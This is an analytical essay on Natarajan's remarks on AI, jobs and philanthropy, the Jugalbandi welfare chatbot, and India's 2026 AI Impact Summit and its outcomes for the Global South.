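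Citing a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, Natarajan reportedly said in Kyoto that AI would cause more job losses in the Global North, while the South would gain some new jobs. This was probably the August 2023 study in which the ILO estimated that generative AI exposed 5.5 per cent of employment in high-income countries to automation, against 0.4 per cent in low-income ones. But when an audience member at the toolkit launch, also in Kyoto, asked about India's reliance on cheap IT labour, Natarajan named software and legal services as areas where AI could disrupt a lot of work.

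The ILO figures are inconclusive for India, which belongs to neither income group, and exposure isn't the same as job loss. The later chapter on India and Indonesia by Natarajan and colleagues is less reassuring than the Kyoto remark. They warn that many online gig jobs are easy to automate and expect a significant shift.

There is better evidence that the South gained some work. Context put India's labelling workforce in 2023 at about 50,000 freelancers and 20,000 full-time staff, and quoted an industry forecast of up to a million full-time and part-time workers by 2030. The forecast came from a trade body with an interest in growth, and Uber's pilot suggests that some of the new labellers will be drivers supplementing their income. Workers can also lose these jobs overnight, as Kenyans did when the platform Remotasks left Kenya. None of these sources compares job losses in the North with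 those in the South, so the main part of the claim remains untested.

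## From late 2025: public-interest AI and India's role as summit host

In late 2025 Natarajan spoke at the Asia-Pacific Meeting on AI and Philanthropy in Bengaluru, which brought together foundations and researchers. Swissnex, Switzerland's science and innovation network, published a mostly paraphrased account of her talk on 22 December.

Natarajan thought the common donor view of AI as a tool, for example to find the right households for a welfare scheme more cheaply, left out the conditions in which the technology is developing. A few private companies control enormous amounts of data, and governments are withdrawing from parts of public life while services move online. Digital systems also tailor information so closely that people no longer share the same view of the world.

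Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a widow's pension. If a foreign company owns the model behind it, that company can raise the price or end the service. Her neighbour may get a different answer without either of them knowing. If the state has closed the local welfare office, she has nobody to ask when the answer looks wrong, which makes the chatbot much more worrying than it would be with an office open nearby.

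Swissnex reports no evidence for the three conditions, and they don't fit India equally well. The power of a few companies is easy to see. But India's government plans to provide more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). A state that does this is hardly withdrawing, though it may still be reluctant to regulate. The condition about tailored content isn't specific to AI, because social media tailored what people saw long before chatbots did.

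### Two duties for donors

Natarajan said philanthropy has two duties, to do more good and to do less harm. The first means funding public-interest AI. Her example was a WhatsApp service that answers questions such as "what schemes and welfare programmes am I eligible for?" and can increasingly help people apply. Such services rarely make much profit. She also wanted donors to fund better oversight, long-term skills and inclusive data. Inclusive data is needed because models carry over the biases of dominant languages. She said that when technology fails, it is usually because its makers ignore how people live and make decisions.

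Under the second duty, donors would support fact-checkers and groups that monitor election misinformation. They would also fund research on how algorithms influence what people see, buy or believe without their noticing, even when the subject is politically awkward. Natarajan also pointed to the energy, water and land that AI uses, and warned that sustainability indicators can leave out a larger ethical question about people's relationship with the planet.

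A donor can't always separate the two duties. A welfare guide that mentions only three of the ten schemes a family qualifies for influences that family's choices without their knowledge, and the data centre it runs in uses power and water. Whoever funds the guide should therefore also fund the work of looking for its harms.

Donors are most useful when they fund work whose results might embarrass a company or a ministry, because neither has much reason to pay for it. At the same meeting, Natasha Joshi of Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies listed legal aid, research on digital harms and early warning of new forms of exploitation, according to Swissnex's *Philanthropy and AI* (2025). Prachi Karkhanis of Wadhwani AI, which builds tools for Indian public programmes, wanted money for training frontline users and for long-term evaluation. She said many AI projects never get beyond a promising pilot.

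The case is weaker for language data, because companies already pay for some of it. Swissnex's *What AI Looks Like When It Works for People, Not Profit* describes Project Vaani, in which Google helps collect speech in under-represented Indian languages. Donors could still pay for recordings of dialects that no company wants, or make sure anyone can use the recordings.

It is less certain that Asian donors would take on the awkward subjects. Kithmina Hewage of the Centre for Asian Philanthropy and Society told the meeting that philanthropy in much of Asia has close ties to business and government. A foundation that depends on a ministry's goodwill is unlikely to fund a study of that ministry's election propaganda. Hewage's organisation also found that only 23 per cent of Indian social-sector groups had cybersecurity protections, so a charity that feeds welfare applicants' details into an AI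 system may not be able to keep those details safe.

Another problem is that donors are unelected. Natarajan complained that foundations often miss debates on AI policy and arrive after others have set the standards, but some already take part. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Sushant Kumar of Kalpa Impact, a partner of the Rockefeller Foundation, said its research had helped a government-led working group on AI resources. The group proposed MAITRI, a voluntary platform through which countries would share computing power, data and models. To its credit, Kumar's team invited comments on its report. Still, people who arrive with a finished analysis can narrow the options before any parliament discusses them, an influence that a village women's group doesn't have.

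Donors can reasonably pay for evidence, testing and legal help, as long as elected officials decide who gets a benefit and which systems the state buys. Foundations should still publish what they fund and the results, including failures. Swissnex reports no answer from Natarajan to the objection that donors are unelected. Near the end of her talk, she quoted Yeats's line that "the worst are full of passionate intensity" and urged donors to act with confidence. Timid donors may need that advice, but the public needs a way to say no to unelected donors, especially confident ones.

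### A welfare guide in practice

India already had a service much like the one Natarajan described. Jugalbandi, a chatbot that reached villagers in Haryana in April 2023, answers questions about government programmes over WhatsApp. According to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*, one model turned a spoken question into text and another translated it into English. An OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud then found the relevant information, and other software translated the answer and read it aloud.

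Each of the five steps can introduce an error. If each step went right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, only about 77 of every 100 spoken questions would get through without a mistake. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and newer models should do better. But testing each model separately could make the whole service look more reliable than it is.

Coverage was a bigger limitation. Soon after launch, Jugalbandi handled 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes, or less than 1 per cent. If those were the largest programmes, they might have met many people's needs. But a user who heard that no programme was suitable couldn't tell whether they were ineligible or the programme was missing from the database.

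There is little evidence of benefit. Microsoft, which supplied part of the technology, describes an 18-year-old student who used the chatbot to find a scholarship and was still waiting to hear whether she had got it. Later, one of the chatbot's creators told a conference that women domestic workers in Bengaluru had been comfortable and satisfied with it in early tests. He said in ThePrint's *Haryana farmers' AI Jugalbandi, Bengaluru's Sarvam* that without it they would depend on husbands or children to learn about schemes. That independence has some value even if it brings in no money, though people can also be satisfied with clear but wrong answers.

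A limited search found no independent evaluation of whether Jugalbandi's users received more benefits. A good evaluation would compare them with similar people who used the ordinary village service centre, counting approved applications and payments a year later. It would also count eligible people the chatbot turned away. Karkhanis wanted donors to fund this kind of slow, unprofitable work.

Errors matter more when software fills in forms than when it answers questions, because a wrong digit on a form can lose someone a benefit. *FormBharo* (2026), a paper on a voice agent for rural India, warns that incorrect data could delay or deny access to care, and calls for ways to confirm or correct what the agent has recorded.

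Jugalbandi also shows that public-interest AI is hard to separate from large companies. Its language models came from AI4Bharat, a research centre at IIT Madras with backing from the government, Nilekani Philanthropies and Microsoft. Indian researchers controlled much of the service, but in 2023 it needed an American company's model to answer questions.

### From "safety" to "impact"

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments discussed catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and agreed that states should help test them before release. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Paris summit of 2025 gave more attention to sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain declined to sign its statement.

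India took this shift further at the New Delhi summit. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, called for "concrete, measurable impact" and presented it as the first global AI summit in the Global South. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, where the preferred phrase was "secure and trusted AI".

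Balaraman Ravindran, the IIT Madras professor who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, rejects the idea that India abandoned safety. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he estimates that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to show how much time went to safety.

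He has a better argument about priorities. He said countries that hope to use AI for basic healthcare and schooling shouldn't begin with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". He gave no basis for the number, and his argument is much weaker if the real risk is far higher. A health ministry can also care about both basic services and existential risk, since the successor to a model that helps a rural clinic today may be dangerous to everyone.

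### India as leader and customer

A month before the summit, Aapti, the AI Now Institute and a group called The Maybe launched "Reframing Impact", a series that included 12 interviews with critics and technologists. One is Karen Hao's interview about "data rich" countries. Others cover sovereignty, climate, open source and the use of AI for development, according to the AI Now Institute. Natarajan is not among the interviewees.

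Natarajan did not write the launch essay either, but her Aapti co-founder Astha Kapoor is one of its four authors. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, argue that India wants to lead the Global South while depending on large technology companies for infrastructure and innovation. They suspect that India's promotion of itself as the "use case capital" of the world mainly offers foreign companies more customers and data. They ask whether Indian start-ups will be more than "barnacles on the hull" of the companies that own the models and computing power.

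India's claim to offer a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese approaches, rests largely on its digital public infrastructure. This includes Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and UPI, the instant payment system. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate UPI, and that automated decisions have excluded people from welfare.

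The comparison with payments may make India's position in AI look stronger than it is. Foreign firms run the most popular payment apps, but they do so on an Indian system with rules set in India. In AI, Indian apps often run on foreign models. They could switch to models from Indian developers such as Sarvam AI if those models were good enough. Public computing power would help the developers reach that standard only if they can also get data, staff and paying users.

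Deshmukh and colleagues also consider whether civil society should attend such summits. They describe invitation-only meetings where very few activists join the private talks between governments and industry, but conclude that the language of "impact" gives critics an opening. That seems right for groups that can afford to send someone, though those with less money may get more from fighting a data centre or a faulty welfare system at home.

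### What the summit delivered

Ninety-two countries endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Singh and colleagues see this as proof that a Southern country can set the terms of a global technology debate. But the declaration is voluntary, and the United States used the summit to oppose any mechanism for governing AI globally. Governments with little else in common may have signed because the text required so little of them. Ravindran acknowledges this trade-off, saying that almost none of the 22 countries that backed his group's guidance note on AI policy would have done so if it had been prescriptive.

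The companies' promises are easier to check. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Ravindran says two companies declined to sign. A journalist or researcher can ask each signatory for its results in Santali or Swahili, although a company that has none faces no consequences.

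Two planned shared libraries have an uncertain future. The Trusted AI Commons would collect safety tests for places with few resources, but Ravindran says it doesn't have enough money to develop new ones. The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI, such as a tool for Indian courts that is now being tested in Africa. Carnegie India helped create it, so its scholars' praise should be treated with some caution, but they also propose adding failed projects, which would teach officials a lot when they decide what to buy.

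The largest figures announced at the summit were for investment, at more than $200 billion. Much of this is for data centres, which are relevant to Natarajan's worry about water and land. Singh and colleagues report that India has no binding national policy on data centres and doesn't explicitly require an environmental impact assessment for them. Most of India's data centres are in five water-stressed urban areas, including Bengaluru and Chennai, so the people who go short of water may live near the engineers as well as far from them.

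Even the basic figures are unclear. The same essays estimate that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres of water per megawatt each year, or about 38 billion litres for India's 1,500 megawatts in 2025, but they put the national total at 150 billion. The larger figure may include water used to generate electricity. Natarajan is right that indicators can't settle the ethical question, but a town still needs reliable ones when it negotiates with a data centre operator.

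After the summit, two of the launch essay's authors called its commitments vague and said that organisers had preferred spectacle to meaningful impact. Their essay, AI Now Institute's *Beyond Impact Lingo*, recommends demanding evidence, recording failures and pooling computing power among small groups. These critics and the more favourable scholars at Carnegie India want much the same thing, at least on evidence and failures.

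### A Southern network for testing AI

On 20 February 2026, research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year, covering multilingual tests, gender-related harms, government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and AI in healthcare.

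At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why local testing matters. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency, and a test translated from English would probably not reveal the problem.

Finding such failures doesn't oblige anyone to fix them. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". This makes the network's work on purchasing promising, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test in the languages its patients speak. That works only if the ministry has an alternative and the network is willing to publish bad results. Microsoft offered the network infrastructure and data, and India's government supported it from the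 start, so the network will need to show that it can criticise both.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late". He said Kenya was the only Southern member of the international group of AI safety institutes, and that the "global north" of AI was really two countries and a few companies. By his account, most rich countries also lack power over the leading models. A Southern network might therefore find allies in Europe.

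### Natarajan and the international forums

Natarajan did not speak at the network's launch. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, one of the network's founders, lists her on its website but attributes no position to her. Searches found no statement by her on the New Delhi summit. Aapti took part in the summit through other people. Rodriguez's *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future* reports that Vinay Narayan joined a roundtable on global governance that Aapti co-hosted. Aapti also helped to organise a symposium on participatory AI. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute regretted that the symposium was a "fringe event".

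No statement by Natarajan on India's 2023 G20 presidency turned up either. That August, the group's digital ministers agreed on a description of digital public infrastructure, which Carnegie India's *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023) says few had thought possible. In *Defining the Digital Public Infrastructure Approach*, Kapoor and Watson (2023) urged the G20 to build a shared vocabulary for this infrastructure. Kapoor's later criticism of India's systems doesn't contradict this, since someone can support a shared definition and still object to how a government uses the infrastructure.

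Natarajan was on the programme of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. GPAI (2024) describes India as its chair. NeGD's *Event Schedule*, apparently for the partnership's December 2023 summit in New Delhi, lists her on a panel about "mitigating social risks", alongside speakers from UNESCO and Google. No record of her remarks has surfaced.

The available sources contain no view from Natarajan on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The closest is Swissnex's announcement of her Bengaluru lecture, *Asia-Pacific Meeting on AI and Philanthropy*, which advertised a discussion of how donors could strengthen policy on "safety and bias". The organisers may well have chosen those words, and Swissnex's later account of the talk doesn't explain what she meant by safety.
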